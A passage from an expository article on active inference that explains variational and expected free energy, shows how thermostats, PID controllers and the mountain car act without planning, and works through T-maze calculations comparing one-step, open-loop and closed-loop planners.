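# Planning in active inference: whether it follows from minimising expected free energy, and whether an agent needs it

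## What active inference is, and three questions about planning

Active inference is a theory of perception and action in which an agent keeps a probabilistic model of its world and acts to make its observations fit that model. The neuroscientist Karl Friston, of University College London, developed it with his colleagues as an account of the brain. Researchers have since used it to simulate eye movements, reading, navigation and hallucinations, and to build artificial agents that play video games. In their 2022 textbook, *Active Inference*, Parr, Pezzulo and Friston present it as a theory of perception, planning and action in terms of probabilistic inference. Researchers disagree about whether the theory's basic principle implies planning or whether theorists added it to cover deliberate choice.

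Active inference is based on the free energy principle, under which one can describe anything that persists as a distinct thing as minimising a quantity called variational free energy. The reasoning starts from the fact that an organism has to stay within a limited range of states to survive. *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel, 2009) illustrates this with a fish out of water. States outside the range are improbable for that kind of organism. Information theory measures the improbability of an observation $o$ by its *surprise*, $-\ln P(o)$, and an organism whose surprise stays low over time stays among the states that are normal for it. Surprise in this sense is a number and doesn't imply that the organism feels anything.

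An old objection is that an organism trying to avoid surprise should find a dark room and stay there. Friston and colleagues agree that this describes going to bed, but they reply that the organism cannot stay indefinitely because it will eventually become dehydrated or low on blood sugar, and those states are also surprising.

Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces*, separate the principle from the *process theories* that accompany it. They derive the principle from assumptions about living systems, chiefly that they persist and that a boundary (a Markov blanket) separates them from their surroundings. A process theory is a hypothesis about the computations a brain might use to implement the principle. The difference matters for planning because a system can be correctly described as minimising some quantity whether or not it calculates anything.

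### The generative model and variational free energy

Suppose a person wakes at night and feels cold. The cold is an observation, and its cause is hidden: the blanket may have slid off, the window may be open, or the heating may have failed. A *generative model* is the agent's joint probability distribution over hidden states $s$ and observations $o$. In the simplest case it has two factors,

$$P(o,s) = P(o \mid s)\,P(s),$$

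where $P(s)$ gives the probability of each cause before the observation and $P(o \mid s)$ gives the probability of feeling cold under each cause. Fuller versions add time and action. In *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025), for example, the model covers the states and observations at every time step, the sequence of actions, and the parameters that link them all. Active inference papers call such distributions "beliefs", and the term carries no suggestion of conscious opinion.

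To find the surprise of the cold exactly, the agent would have to add up its probability under every possible hidden state. Realistic models have far too many states for that. The agent instead keeps an approximate distribution $Q(s)$ over the causes and evaluates the *variational free energy* (VFE):

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{Q(s)}\big[\ln Q(s) - \ln P(o,s)\big] = D_{KL}\big[Q(s)\,\|\,P(s \mid o)\big] - \ln P(o).$$

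Here $\mathbb{E}_{Q(s)}$ means an average under $Q$, and $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The first expression contains only things the agent has, namely its approximate beliefs, its model and the observation. The second shows that $F$ is useful as an upper bound on the surprise $-\ln P(o)$, because a divergence is never negative. $F$ equals the surprise when $Q$ matches the true posterior $P(s \mid o)$ given by Bayes' rule.

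VFE is also equal to complexity minus accuracy. Complexity is the distance between $Q(s)$ and the prior $P(s)$, and accuracy is how well the supposed causes predict the observation. A burglar opening the window would explain the cold well, but this explanation is far from what the sleeper believed beforehand. A fallen blanket explains the cold about as well and requires a smaller change in belief, so it gives a lower VFE.

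Perception and action lower VFE in different ways. When the sleeper works out that the blanket has gone, $Q$ moves closer to the posterior and $F$ falls towards the surprise, but the cold is still just as surprising. Pulling the blanket back up changes the next observation and therefore the surprise.

### Goals as expectations

Active inference represents an agent's goals as *prior preferences*, a probability distribution over the outcomes or states the agent expects. The sleeper's model gives warmth a high probability, so cold is surprising, and the sleeper will get warm if it acts to reduce its surprise. On this view, some preferences are innate. Da Costa and colleagues give the example of the expectation that human body temperature is around 37 °C, which experience cannot revise.

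Prior preferences in active inference play the role that reward plays in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn to maximise a numerical reward. In *Active inference*, a comparison of the two approaches, Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) accept that a reward function can be read as the logarithm of a preference distribution, and vice versa, but they still see a difference in what the agent aims for. A reward maximiser tries to spend all its time in the most rewarding state, while an agent that matches a distribution tries to visit outcomes in proportion to their preferred probability.

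The word "expects" can mean either "predicts" or "prefers" here. A sleeper whose heating has failed predicts a cold morning but prefers a warm one. If the sleeper also used the preferred distribution to interpret the chill, they would lean towards inferring that the room was warm. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, therefore give the preferred distribution its own symbol and call the model that contains it biased.

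### From present to future free energy

Early accounts of action in the theory did not involve planning. Friston, Kilner and Harrison (2006), in *A free energy principle for the brain*, proposed that a system can lower its free energy through perception, which changes the distribution it encodes, or through action, which changes how it samples the environment. Three years later, Friston and colleagues gave an explicit equation for action as gradient descent on present free energy, in which the agent shifts its action at each moment in the direction that most reduces $F$. Since action can influence $F$ only through the senses, this amounts to cancelling the difference between what the agent senses and what it predicts. The generative model in this scheme produces the predictions that action fulfils, but contains no actions itself.

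In one simulation by Friston and colleagues, the agent's model predicted motion along a Lorenz attractor, a well-known looping, chaotic path. The simulated environment had no such dynamics, and its states decayed to rest when left alone. The agent nevertheless drove itself along the predicted path and stayed on it when an outside force pushed it. When action was switched off, it wandered around the resting point. The agent never compared possible futures. Friston and colleagues recognised that exploration was hard to fit into this account, since an agent that samples what it expects seems to have no reason to look for anything new. They suggested that a random search for observations with low free energy might account for exploration.

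This scheme accounts well for a sleeper who pulls up a blanket, but less well for one who is weighing whether to get up and shut the window, because getting up makes the sleeper colder for a minute. In *An Active Inference view of cognitive control*, Pezzulo (2012) noted that most studies until then had dealt with control in the moment. He proposed that control systems in early organisms came to predict increasingly distant consequences of behaviour offline, without moving. In *The anatomy of choice*, Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues gave agents a prior belief that their actions minimise the divergence between desired states and the states they can attain in the future. In *Active inference and epistemic value*, Friston, Rigoli and colleagues (2015) based their treatment of choice on the premise that agents minimise the *expected free energy* of future outcomes. That has been the standard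 account of choice in active inference since.

### Expected free energy

Theorists needed a new quantity because VFE takes an observation as an input. The sleeper has felt the cold and can evaluate $F$ for it. But the sleeper doesn't yet know what they will feel after shutting the window, so they have no observation to put into the formula.

Sajid and colleagues describe two changes that lead from VFE to *expected free energy* (EFE), and they call the route heuristic. The agent first averages over the observations that its model predicts for a course of action $\pi$, which lets it evaluate the score before any of them arrive. It then judges those observations by a model that contains its preferences, which they label $C$. For one future time step the result is

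$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{Q(o,s \mid \pi)}\big[\ln Q(s \mid \pi) - \ln P(o,s \mid C)\big],$$

and the score of a longer course of action is the sum over its time steps. The formula looks very much like the one for $F$. Whether $G$ follows from $F$ is in dispute, and a later section examines the derivations.

Authors usually split EFE in one of two ways. The more familiar split separates preferred outcomes from information gain:

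$$G(\pi) \approx -\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(o \mid \pi)}\big[\ln P(o \mid C)\big]}_{\text{preferred outcomes}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(o \mid \pi)}\big[D_{KL}[Q(s \mid o,\pi)\,\|\,Q(s \mid \pi)]\big]}_{\text{information gain}}.$$

Both terms carry a minus sign, so more of either lowers the score, and lower scores are better. The preferred-outcomes term, also called extrinsic or pragmatic value, favours courses of action that probably end in warmth. Information gain, or epistemic value, is the expected change in the agent's beliefs caused by an observation. It favours switching on the lamp, which gives no heat but lets the sleeper see whether the window is open. Once the sleeper knows this, switching on the lamp would add no information, so the term drops to zero. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025) also counts gains in knowledge about the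 model's parameters, and adds a third kind, about the structure of the model itself.

The other split has two costs in it:

$$G(\pi) = \underbrace{D_{KL}\big[Q(s \mid \pi)\,\|\,P(s \mid C)\big]}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(s \mid \pi)}\big[H[P(o \mid s)]\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}.$$

*Risk* is the divergence of predicted from preferred states. An agent that minimises it favours courses of action whose likely results resemble what the agent prefers. *Ambiguity* is the expected uncertainty of observations given states, measured by the entropy $H$. Minimising it leads the agent to go where its senses are reliable. A lit room is less ambiguous than a dark one, where the same dim shape might be a curtain or an open window.

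When the preferences concern hidden states, the two splits agree only approximately. Da Costa and colleagues show that they differ by a further divergence, between two versions of the agent's later beliefs, which authors commonly assume to be small. Many papers, such as *EcoNet* (2025), on managing household energy, avoid this difference by measuring risk over observations. The splits are then exactly equal, but their terms still do not match one for one. For example, if the agent has no preferences among observations, the risk term favours courses of action that could lead to many different observations and the ambiguity term favours states that each produce a distinctive one, so together they favour seeking information.

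Removing parts of EFE recovers older theories, and Da Costa and colleagues count this in EFE's favour. Removing preferences leaves the information gain that statisticians use to design experiments. If we remove information gain instead, the agent maximises expected utility, as in classical decision theory.

EFE affects behaviour through the agent's prior over courses of action. The lower a course of action's EFE, the higher its prior probability, usually by the softmax rule $P(\pi) = \sigma(-G(\pi))$, which turns a list of scores into probabilities. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) calls this one of the key steps in active inference. The agent then infers what it will do by minimising VFE over a model that contains this prior, much as it infers the causes of what it senses. Researchers use the term *planning as inference* for the general approach of finding actions by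 computing a probability distribution over them, given goals.

### Plans and policies

Planning means comparing the predicted consequences of alternative future actions before acting. In standard active inference, the agent compares *plans*, which are fixed sequences of future actions, such as "sit up, switch on the lamp, cross the room, shut the window". A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a distribution over actions, for each state or belief, such as "when cold, pull up whatever cover is nearest". A policy therefore already specifies how to respond when circumstances change, whereas an agent following a plan has to compare plans again if it finds, halfway across the room, that the window is already shut.

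This is hard to follow in the literature because active inference papers generally use "policy" to mean a plan. Sajid and colleagues define a policy as a sequence of actions and contrast it with the state-action policies of reinforcement learning, noting that the two coincide when the sequence is one action long. *Synthetic Spatial Foraging With Active Inference in a Geocaching Task* glosses "policies" as "sequences of actions or plans". One exception is *Active inference and learning*, which extends the optimisation of sequences to include action-state policies, the kind that dynamic programming produces.

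Planning and following a policy also differ in how much computation the agent needs when it acts. Sajid and colleagues describe an agent that searches over action sequences at every time step, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. Da Costa and colleagues let the agent drop a plan once its score falls far behind the best, but concede that this pruning is inadequate for long horizons. With a policy, the work happens earlier, when the agent learns the rule or evolution shapes it.

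### Three questions

Debates about planning in active inference tend to run three questions together. An answer to one does not settle the others.

*Does minimising free energy imply minimising expected free energy?* Da Costa and colleagues present VFE and EFE as two complementary objectives, but also hold that, for systems that satisfy the assumptions of the free energy principle, the most likely courses of action are those with the lowest EFE. Friston and colleagues wrote in 2025 that planning emerges "by placing priors over paths to minimise expected free energy", which could mean that these priors follow from the principle or that the modeller chooses them. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) argues that action selection should ideally result from VFE minimisation itself, and criticises existing planners for relying on procedural algorithms. If minimising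 VFE does not imply minimising EFE, EFE may still be a good score for choosing actions, but its justification will have to come from somewhere other than the free energy principle.

*Does minimising expected free energy require looking ahead at decision time?* The formula for expected free energy, $G$, refers to the future, but an agent might act in ways that score well on it without ever calculating it, for example through a well-trained habit. Friston and colleagues argue that curiosity limits this. Information gain depends on the agent's current beliefs, which change with experience, so they conclude that no mapping from observations to $G$ can be learned. They accept that an agent can learn to infer, but deny that it can learn to be curious. Their argument is about mappings from observations, and leaves open whether the same limit applies to a policy that takes the agent's beliefs as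 input.

*Does being an agent require planning?* That depends largely on how an agent is defined. In the 2009 paper, Friston and colleagues counted an agent as active if it senses some states of the world and can change others, which includes things that never look ahead. *Active inference for action-unaware agents*, however, includes a set of action sequences in its formal definition of an active inference agent. Living bodies seem to both react and anticipate. *Consciousness in active inference* contrasts sweating, which corrects a temperature that has already risen, with allostasis, in which a creature anticipates a need and acts before it arises. But a creature can anticipate a need without comparing possible futures. For example, someone who takes an extra blanket to bed every winter night may now do it out of habit.

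## Regulators that act without planning

The simplest active inference agents act by gradient descent on present free energy alone. For an action $a$ and an observation $o$, the chain rule splits the gradient into two factors:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = -k\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a} = -k\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial o}\,\frac{\partial o}{\partial a},$$

where $k$ sets how fast the action changes. If the noise in the model is Gaussian, $\partial F/\partial o$ is a weighted prediction error, the difference between what the agent senses and what it expects. The other factor, $\partial o/\partial a$, is the effect of the action on the senses, and the agent has to get it from somewhere. Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *PID Control as a Process of Active Inference with Linear Generative Models*, explain that active inference treats it as innate knowledge, which organisms acquired through evolution in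 the form of reflex arcs.

A reflex arc is a short nerve circuit from a sense organ to a muscle, such as the one behind the knee jerk. In *Active inference, eye movements and oculomotor delays*, Perrinet, Adams and Friston (2016) propose that the brain controls eye movements by sending predictions of the signals from the eye muscles' position sensors, rather than motor commands. In their account, reflex arcs in the brainstem then move the eye until the signals match the predictions.

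The agent could also remove a prediction error by revising its estimate of the world. How far it does so depends on *precision*, the inverse variance of a noise term, which weights the corresponding error. Suppose the model has one hidden state, a prior expectation $\eta$ for it and a noisy sensor. Up to constants,

$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\pi_o(o-\mu)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\pi_\eta(\mu-\eta)^2,$$

where $\mu$ is the agent's estimate and the two $\pi$s are precisions. If the prior expectation is 20 degrees and the sensor reads 16, equal precisions put the best estimate at 18. If the prior is 99 times as precise as the sensor, the best estimate is 19.96, and almost the whole error remains for action to remove. A sleeper whose preference for warmth led them to misread a chill would be making a mistake, but a regulator of this kind depends on that bias.

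### A thermostat

In the limiting case the estimate stays at 20 degrees whatever the sensor reads, so $F = \tfrac{1}{2}(s-20)^2$. Here $s$ is the room temperature, which the thermostat senses without noise. The room loses heat to the outside, where it is 10 degrees, and gains heat from a heater with output $a$:

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = -0.1\,(s-10) + a.$$

The thermostat assumes only that more heating means a higher reading. With $\partial s/\partial a$ set to 1 and $k$ to 0.01, the update rule becomes

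$$\frac{da}{dt} = -0.01\,(s-20).$$

The heater's output keeps changing as long as the room is not at 20 degrees, so the system can be steady only at $s = 20$. There the heater must replace the heat the room loses, so $a = 0.1 \times (20 - 10) = 1$. With time in minutes, a room that starts at 10 degrees with the heater off overshoots to about 21.6 degrees after 36 minutes and then settles at 20.

If the outside temperature then falls from 10 to 5 degrees, the room cools to about 17.3 degrees in the first 12 minutes. The error raises the heater's output, and the system settles at $s = 20$ again, this time with $a = 1.5$. The thermostat does this without a variable for the outside temperature.

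Engineers call this *integral control*, because the heater's output is a running total of past errors. A heater whose output was proportional to the current error, say $a = 0.4\,(20-s)$, would settle at 18 degrees, and then at 17 after the outside cooled, because it produces heat only when there is an error. The integral controller can hold the room at exactly 20 because the total persists when the error is zero, so the heater keeps producing heat. Its rule uses the present and the accumulated past, but it does not represent future temperatures or compare alternatives.

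An observer could still work out the outside temperature from the heater's final output, and might conclude that the thermostat contains a model of its surroundings. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) discusses a similar device, the Watt governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine with spinning weights. It concludes that the governor is better described as *being* a model, from an observer's point of view, than as *having* one that it uses for inference. On this account, we can justify attributing a model to a system if doing so yields new testable predictions. The two equations above already predict everything the thermostat does, so attributing a model to it would add none. Whether such a device counts as an agent is a separate question, which comes up again with the neurons that play Pong.

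### PID control

A *PID controller* sums three responses, which are proportional to the current error, the integral of past errors and the error's rate of change (its derivative). Baltieri and Buckley report that more than 90% of industrial controllers use PID or a version without the derivative term.

They derive this scheme from active inference by giving the agent a linear model in *generalised coordinates*, which describe a variable by its value, its velocity, its acceleration and so on. The model contains a single hidden state that settles almost at once to the target $\eta$, and it assigns the sensors low precision. The agent's estimates then collapse onto the target, and the update rule becomes

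$$\frac{da}{dt} \approx \pi\,(\eta - o) + \pi'\,(\eta' - o') + \pi''\,(\eta'' - o''),$$

where one prime marks a velocity and two mark an acceleration. Integrating over time gives the action itself. The error in value then becomes the integral term, the error in velocity the proportional term, and the error in acceleration the derivative term. The three precisions play the part of the controller's gains, the settings that engineers have to tune.

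The derivation requires the agent to assume that its action affects value, velocity and acceleration equally, which is physically wrong. Baltieri and Buckley accept this, arguing that a model can support control without describing the system accurately. *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference* (2019) illustrates this with a simulated block that an agent must move to a target position. The agent's model contains an imaginary spring and damper pulling the block to the target. The agent's estimates of the block's position and velocity are very inaccurate, but the block still reaches the target, even against an unexpected force.

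Baltieri and Buckley tested their scheme, without the derivative term, as a cruise control for a simulated car with a target speed of 10 km/h and noisy readings of its velocity and acceleration. After 150 seconds they applied a force, like that from wind or a change of slope, that the controller's model did not include. The car slowed briefly and returned to its target speed. In another test, with 20 simulated cars, the controller adjusted its own precisions by minimising free energy before the force arrived. The cars then accumulated less error while recovering, but their speed varied more because the adjusted controller also responded more strongly to noise in its readings.

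The equivalence shows that minimising present free energy is enough for a kind of control that works in factories and that biologists have used to explain how bacteria regulate themselves. It is weaker evidence that active inference explains why such control works, because Baltieri and Buckley chose the linear model, the rapid settling and the simplified effects of action to arrive at PID control, and engineers can explain its success without free energy. The theory adds a way to interpret and tune the gains.

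### Seeking light without a target

The thermostat and the cruise control both have an explicit target. *An active inference implementation of phototaxis* (Baltieri and Buckley, 2017) describes an earlier simulation without one, in which a round vehicle has two light sensors and two motor-driven wheels. The vehicle's model contains only the expectation that each wheel turns at a speed matching the light on the opposite side. It has no map, no position for the lamp and no preferred brightness. When the lamp is to the left, the left sensor reads more light, so the vehicle expects its right wheel to turn faster. It fulfils that expectation by speeding up the right wheel, which turns it left, towards the lamp.

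Ten vehicles with random starting positions and headings all showed this behaviour. In the run for which Baltieri and Buckley plotted free energy, it reached its minimum in less than 0.1 seconds. The vehicle took about two seconds to reach the lamp, so arriving there did not reduce free energy further. The vehicle was satisfying a relation between its sensors and its wheels, and its apparent pursuit of the lamp was a side effect of that relation.

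When the expected relation was changed so that each wheel's speed matched the light on its own side, the vehicle drove away from the lamp. If the vehicle gave its wheel-speed readings high precision and the expected relation low precision, it inferred that its wheels were still, and it never moved. Baltieri and Buckley acknowledge that one could deny that this agent has a generative model in the full sense, since it cannot generate predictions that match its sensory data. They leave tasks such as keeping a fixed distance from the lamp to future work, and suggest that these might need a target brightness.

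### The mountain car

A car that first drives away from its goal appears to show foresight, unlike a vehicle that heads straight for a lamp. In the mountain-car problem, a standard test in reinforcement learning, a car has to park near the top of a hill that is too steep for its engine. It can succeed only by reversing up the opposite slope to gain momentum. Friston and colleagues solved the problem in 2009 with an agent that reduces present free energy.

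Friston and colleagues first built a training environment by adding forces that depended on the car's position and velocity. They adjusted these forces by numerical optimisation until the car would end up near the goal in the long run. The added forces had the same limit as the engine, so the optimised motion also ran up the opposite slope first. The researchers then put the agent into this environment with its own action switched off. Over 16 trials, they pushed the car at random and let the agent learn the motion that followed.

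For the test, Friston and colleagues removed the helpful forces, stopped the learning and switched action on. The agent now expected to move as it had in training, and its action cancelled any difference between the expected motion and what it sensed. The car backed up the opposite slope, climbed to the goal and stayed there, even in a simulated strong wind. As they lowered the precision of the learned expectations, the car first rocked back and forth for longer than necessary, then wavered at the bottom, and finally stopped resisting gravity.

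The apparent foresight came from the optimisation that shaped the training environment. The agent's model contained no actions, so it could not predict what would happen if the car reversed. Friston and colleagues emphasise that their agent needed no value function, the estimate of long-run reward that reinforcement learning normally computes, and this is true of the agent during the test. They also note that the training environment encodes an implicit cost function, so optimising that environment served the purpose of a value function before the agent was placed in it.

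Later papers approach the problem differently. In *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, the agent learns no trajectory beforehand. The designers supply a cost function, the resulting policy generates predictions of motion, and the agent acts to fulfil them. *Simulating Active Inference Processes by Message Passing* gives the agent a horizon of 20 time steps, and the agent infers that it must move left before applying full throttle to the right. The 2009 agent performed much the same manoeuvre without looking ahead, so watching the car is not enough to establish whether the agent plans.

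### Generalised coordinates as short-range prediction

A defender of these regulators could reply that the ones with generalised coordinates do represent a short stretch of the future. A variable's value, velocity and acceleration are the first coefficients of a Taylor series,

$$x(t+\tau) \approx x + \tau x' + \tfrac{1}{2}\tau^2 x'',$$

which extrapolates its path by a time $\tau$. Millidge and colleagues make the same observation, and allow that their own conclusions about EFE, which they reached for discrete time steps, may look different in continuous time.

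Extrapolation improves the thermostat's control. If its rule also includes the term $-0.1\,ds/dt$, the heater responds to how fast the room is cooling as well as to how cold it has become. When the outside temperature falls to 5 degrees, the room cools only to about 18.2 degrees, instead of 17.3, and returns to 20 without overshooting.

Signals from the human retina take about 50 milliseconds to reach the brain areas that detect motion, and a command takes about 40 more to reach the eye muscles. A tennis ball moving at 20 metres per second travels a metre in 50 milliseconds. Perrinet and colleagues simulated an eye following a target and found that sensory and motor delays of 32 milliseconds each made the eye swing back and forth with growing amplitude until tracking failed. Tracking was stable when the agent used generalised coordinates to project its signals forward by the length of the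 delays.

Perrinet and colleagues also found a case where this fails. Once its model treated gaze and target as drawn to the same hidden point, the simulated eye followed a target moving smoothly from side to side more closely on the second cycle than on the first, as human eyes do. The researchers then suppressed the leftward half of the movement, so that the target paused before each sweep to the right, and the improvement vanished. People can learn to anticipate the restart, but the model could not, because it extrapolated from the target's current motion and so predicted that a target at rest would stay at rest. The researchers' remedy was a hierarchical model with a memory of the hidden rhythm.

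Generalised coordinates therefore let an agent predict over short intervals, and a memory can extend those intervals, but the agent still predicts only one course of events. Planning requires comparing what would happen under different actions. Perrinet and colleagues' generative model has no variable for action, so it cannot represent how the target would look if the eye moved differently. A mountain car at rest at the foot of the hill has zero velocity and zero acceleration, so an agent that extrapolates from these values predicts that the car will stay where it is.

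### Information for later use

Acting on present free energy also rules out seeking information for later use. Suppose the thermostat could switch on an outdoor sensor that would detect an approaching cold night in time to start heating early. Switching on the sensor doesn't change the indoor temperature, so $\partial s/\partial a$ is zero for this action and the update rule never selects it, however useful the information would be. The random search that Friston and colleagues proposed as a source of exploration would sometimes switch on the sensor, but no more often when the weather was uncertain than when it was settled.

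A designer could give the thermostat a prior expectation of receiving an outdoor reading every evening, much as the training environment gave the car an expectation of reversing. The thermostat would then take the reading every evening, even when the answer was already clear. To observe only when it is worthwhile, an agent needs some way to value an observation before it arrives. EFE provides this through its information-gain term.

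## A maze with a cue: choosing actions by expected free energy

In *Active inference and epistemic value*, Friston and colleagues used a simulated rat in a T-shaped maze to show how an agent can value an observation before making it. The rat starts at the centre. One of the two upper arms probably holds a reward. The rat doesn't know which, but it can find out from a cue in the lower arm. It has two moves and cannot leave an upper arm once it has entered. It can either guess and enter an upper arm at once, or use its first move to visit the cue and its second to enter the arm the cue indicates.

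The simulated rat went to the cue first and then to the indicated arm. Friston and colleagues describe this as a general pattern in which an agent seeks information until none is left to gain, then pursues its preferred outcomes. The maze became a standard test, and the next section covers the rival scores theorists have since tried on it.

### The algorithm

The rat's generative model is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), in which a hidden state changes step by step under the agent's actions and the agent sees only observations that depend on that state. In the maze, the hidden state consists of the rat's location and the side the reward is on. The rat can always tell where it is, but not where the reward is. The standard algorithm repeats the following cycle.

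1. The agent infers the present state. It predicts the state from its previous beliefs and its last action, then corrects the prediction with the new observation:
$$Q(s_t) \propto P(o_t \mid s_t)\sum_{s_{t-1}} P(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\,Q(s_{t-1}).$$
This is Bayes' rule, and it gives the beliefs with the lowest VFE.

2. The agent lists the possible plans up to its *planning horizon*, the number of steps it looks ahead. For each plan, it predicts the states and observations at every step.

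3. It scores each plan by adding up the EFE of those steps.

4. It turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, $P(\pi) \propto \exp(-\gamma\, G(\pi))$. The precision $\gamma$ sets how strongly the agent favours the best plans. Friston and colleagues treat it as the agent's confidence in its plans and infer it along with everything else. They also point out that its changes in the simulations resemble the firing of dopamine neurons in conditioning experiments.

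5. It adds up the probabilities of all the plans that begin with each action, and takes the action with the highest total. Some versions draw an action at random from these probabilities instead.

6. It receives a new observation and returns to the first step, where it compares plans again from its new beliefs.

Only the first step minimises the VFE of an observation the agent has received. The agent compares futures in steps two to four, which the thermostat and the mountain car in the previous section lacked.

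### One step ahead

A simplified maze makes it possible to do the whole calculation by hand. The reward is on the left or the right with equal chance, and the cue names the correct side with certainty. The correct arm pays out 90% of the time and the wrong arm 10% of the time. From the cue, the rat can go straight to either arm, and it cannot leave an arm. The logarithm of its preference is +2 for a reward, −2 for an arm that doesn't pay and 0 for any other outcome. A reward is thus about 7.4 times as probable as a neutral outcome under the preference distribution. (Normalising the distribution would add the same constant to every score, so the constant can be left out.)

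Suppose first that the rat looks only one step ahead. At the cue it expects a neutral outcome, worth 0. Its uncertainty about two equally likely sides is $\ln 2 = 0.69$, measured in natural units called nats, and the cue removes all of it. The EFE of going to the cue is therefore

$$G(\text{cue}) = -0 - 0.69 = -0.69.$$

An arm chosen blindly pays half the time, so its expected log preference is $0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times (-2) = 0$. Entering the arm still gives some information, because a payout suggests that the rat has picked the correct side. Either outcome would leave the rat 90% sure of the side, with an uncertainty of 0.33 nats, so the expected gain is $0.69 - 0.33 = 0.37$ after rounding, and

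$$G(\text{arm}) = -0 - 0.37 = -0.37.$$

Waiting at the centre brings neither reward nor information and scores 0. With a precision of 1, the softmax gives the cue a probability of 34%, each arm 25% and waiting 17%. A precision of 5 raises the cue's probability to 70%.

Once the cue has indicated "left", the rat is certain of the side and has nothing more to learn. The left arm now has an expected log preference of $0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times (-2) = 1.6$, so its EFE is −1.6. The EFE is 0 for looking at the cue again and +1.6 for the right arm. The rat therefore goes left and finds the reward nine times out of ten, compared with half the time if it had guessed without the cue.

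A horizon of one step is enough here because EFE rewards information in the step when the rat receives it, so the rat does not have to work out that knowing the side will be useful on the next move. If the rat looked one step ahead and counted only preferred outcomes, the cue, the arms and waiting would all score 0, and it would have no reason to visit the cue.

### Two steps ahead

A rat that looks two steps ahead can also take into account what it will do with the information. This is *closed-loop planning*, in which the agent considers how its later actions will depend on what it observes on the way. The calculation is easiest if it starts from the last move. A rat that knows the side will enter the correct arm, for −1.6, and a rat at the centre that doesn't know will go to the cue, for −0.69. Adding the first move gives

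$$G(\text{cue first}) = -0.69 - 1.6 = -2.29.$$

If the rat enters an arm first, it has to stay there, and the arm either pays or doesn't pay a second time. From the rat's present point of view, the expected preference of that second outcome is again 0. The second outcome would also tell the rat less about the side than the first, 0.15 nats instead of 0.37, because the first has already made it fairly sure. The total is

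$$G(\text{arm first}) = -0.37 - 0.15 = -0.51,$$

after rounding. Waiting first and then visiting the cue scores −0.69. The cue now wins by a wide margin, but the rat moves just as it did with a horizon of one.

The horizon starts to matter when the cue is one move farther away. Suppose an empty passage lies between the centre and the cue. Entering the passage brings neither reward nor information, so it scores 0 one step ahead, while an arm still scores −0.37. The one-step rat therefore gambles on an arm. The two-step closed-loop rat walks to the cue, because going through the passage to the cue scores −0.69, while entering an arm and staying there scores −0.51. With two empty passages in the way, the two-step rat would gamble on an arm too.

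However, an agent doesn't need an information-gain term to visit the cue. In the original maze, a closed-loop planner that counts only preferred outcomes and looks two steps ahead goes to the cue first, because doing so is worth $0 + 1.6 = 1.6$ and entering an arm first is worth 0. The cue is valuable to this planner because a better-informed rat will collect more reward. With the passage in place, the planner needs to look three steps ahead, since walking to the cue and gambling are worth the same over two steps. The information-gain term therefore shortens the horizon needed in this maze by one step.

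### Fixed plans count the same information twice

The standard algorithm instead scores fixed plans. It predicts the later steps of each plan without updating its beliefs on what it would have observed earlier in the plan, which control engineers call *open-loop* planning. A rat that compares fixed plans from the centre therefore still treats the two sides as equally likely when it scores the second step, even if the plan's first step is a visit to the cue.

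This changes the scores. "Cue, then left arm" loses its main advantage, because the left arm has an expected preference of 0 when the rat's beliefs are even. The plan now scores $-0.69 - 0.37 = -1.06$. "Cue, then cue" scores $-0.69 - 0.69 = -1.39$, which makes it the best plan, although the rat would learn nothing from the second look. "Left arm, then left arm" scores −0.74 instead of −0.51, because the second visit is also scored as if the rat had learned nothing from the first.

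The rat still behaves sensibly in the original maze. It carries out only the first action of its best plan, sees the cue, and compares plans again with its updated beliefs, so it goes to the correct arm. With the passage in place, the error affects behaviour. "Left arm, then left arm" scores −0.74, lower than the −0.69 for "passage, then cue", so a rat that follows its best fixed plan gambles on an arm. Each score below is for the best course of action that starts in one of two ways, by heading for the cue or by entering an arm.

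| Planner | Original maze: cue first, arm first | Maze with passage: towards cue, arm first |
|---|---|---|
| One step, EFE | −0.69, −0.37: goes to the cue | 0, −0.37: gambles |
| Two steps, EFE, fixed plans | −1.39, −0.74: goes to the cue | −0.69, −0.74: gambles |
| Two steps, EFE, closed loop | −2.29, −0.51: goes to the cue | −0.69, −0.51: walks to the cue |
| Two steps, preferred outcomes only, closed loop (higher is better) | 1.6, 0: goes to the cue | 0, 0: indifferent |

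The same effect appears in a tutorial for pymdp, an open-source Python library for building active inference agents. *Validating Sophisticated Inference (SI) Planning Algorithm using the T-Maze Task* runs both kinds of two-step planner on a similar maze. The cue is right 95% of the time, the correct arm always holds a reward, and the wrong arm always gives a shock. The log preferences are +2 for the reward and −6 for the shock, and the rat can leave an arm. Both agents went to the cue and then to the reward. The agent with fixed plans gave a probability of 81% to going to the cue and 18% to staying at the centre, while the closed-loop agent gave them 98% and less than 1%.

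Recalculating the first agent's scores from these settings reproduces its probabilities. "Cue, then cue" alone receives about 65% of the probability. "Centre, then cue" accounts for most of the 18% for staying put, because an agent that never expects to use the cue loses little by visiting it late. The closed-loop agent takes into account that a wasted first move would leave no time to collect the reward. pymdp describes the two agents as differing in confidence, but the agent with fixed plans also favours the right first move for the wrong reason, since it doesn't expect to use the cue.

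### Sophisticated inference

Friston, Da Costa and colleagues introduced a closed-loop version of the algorithm in 2021 under the name *sophisticated inference*. The agent predicts what it would believe after each possible observation and what it would then do. If $b$ stands for the agent's present beliefs and $g(b,a)$ for the EFE of the next step alone, the score of an action is

$$G(b,a) = g(b,a) + \mathbb{E}_{P(o \mid b,a)}\Big[\min_{a'} G(b_o,a')\Big],$$

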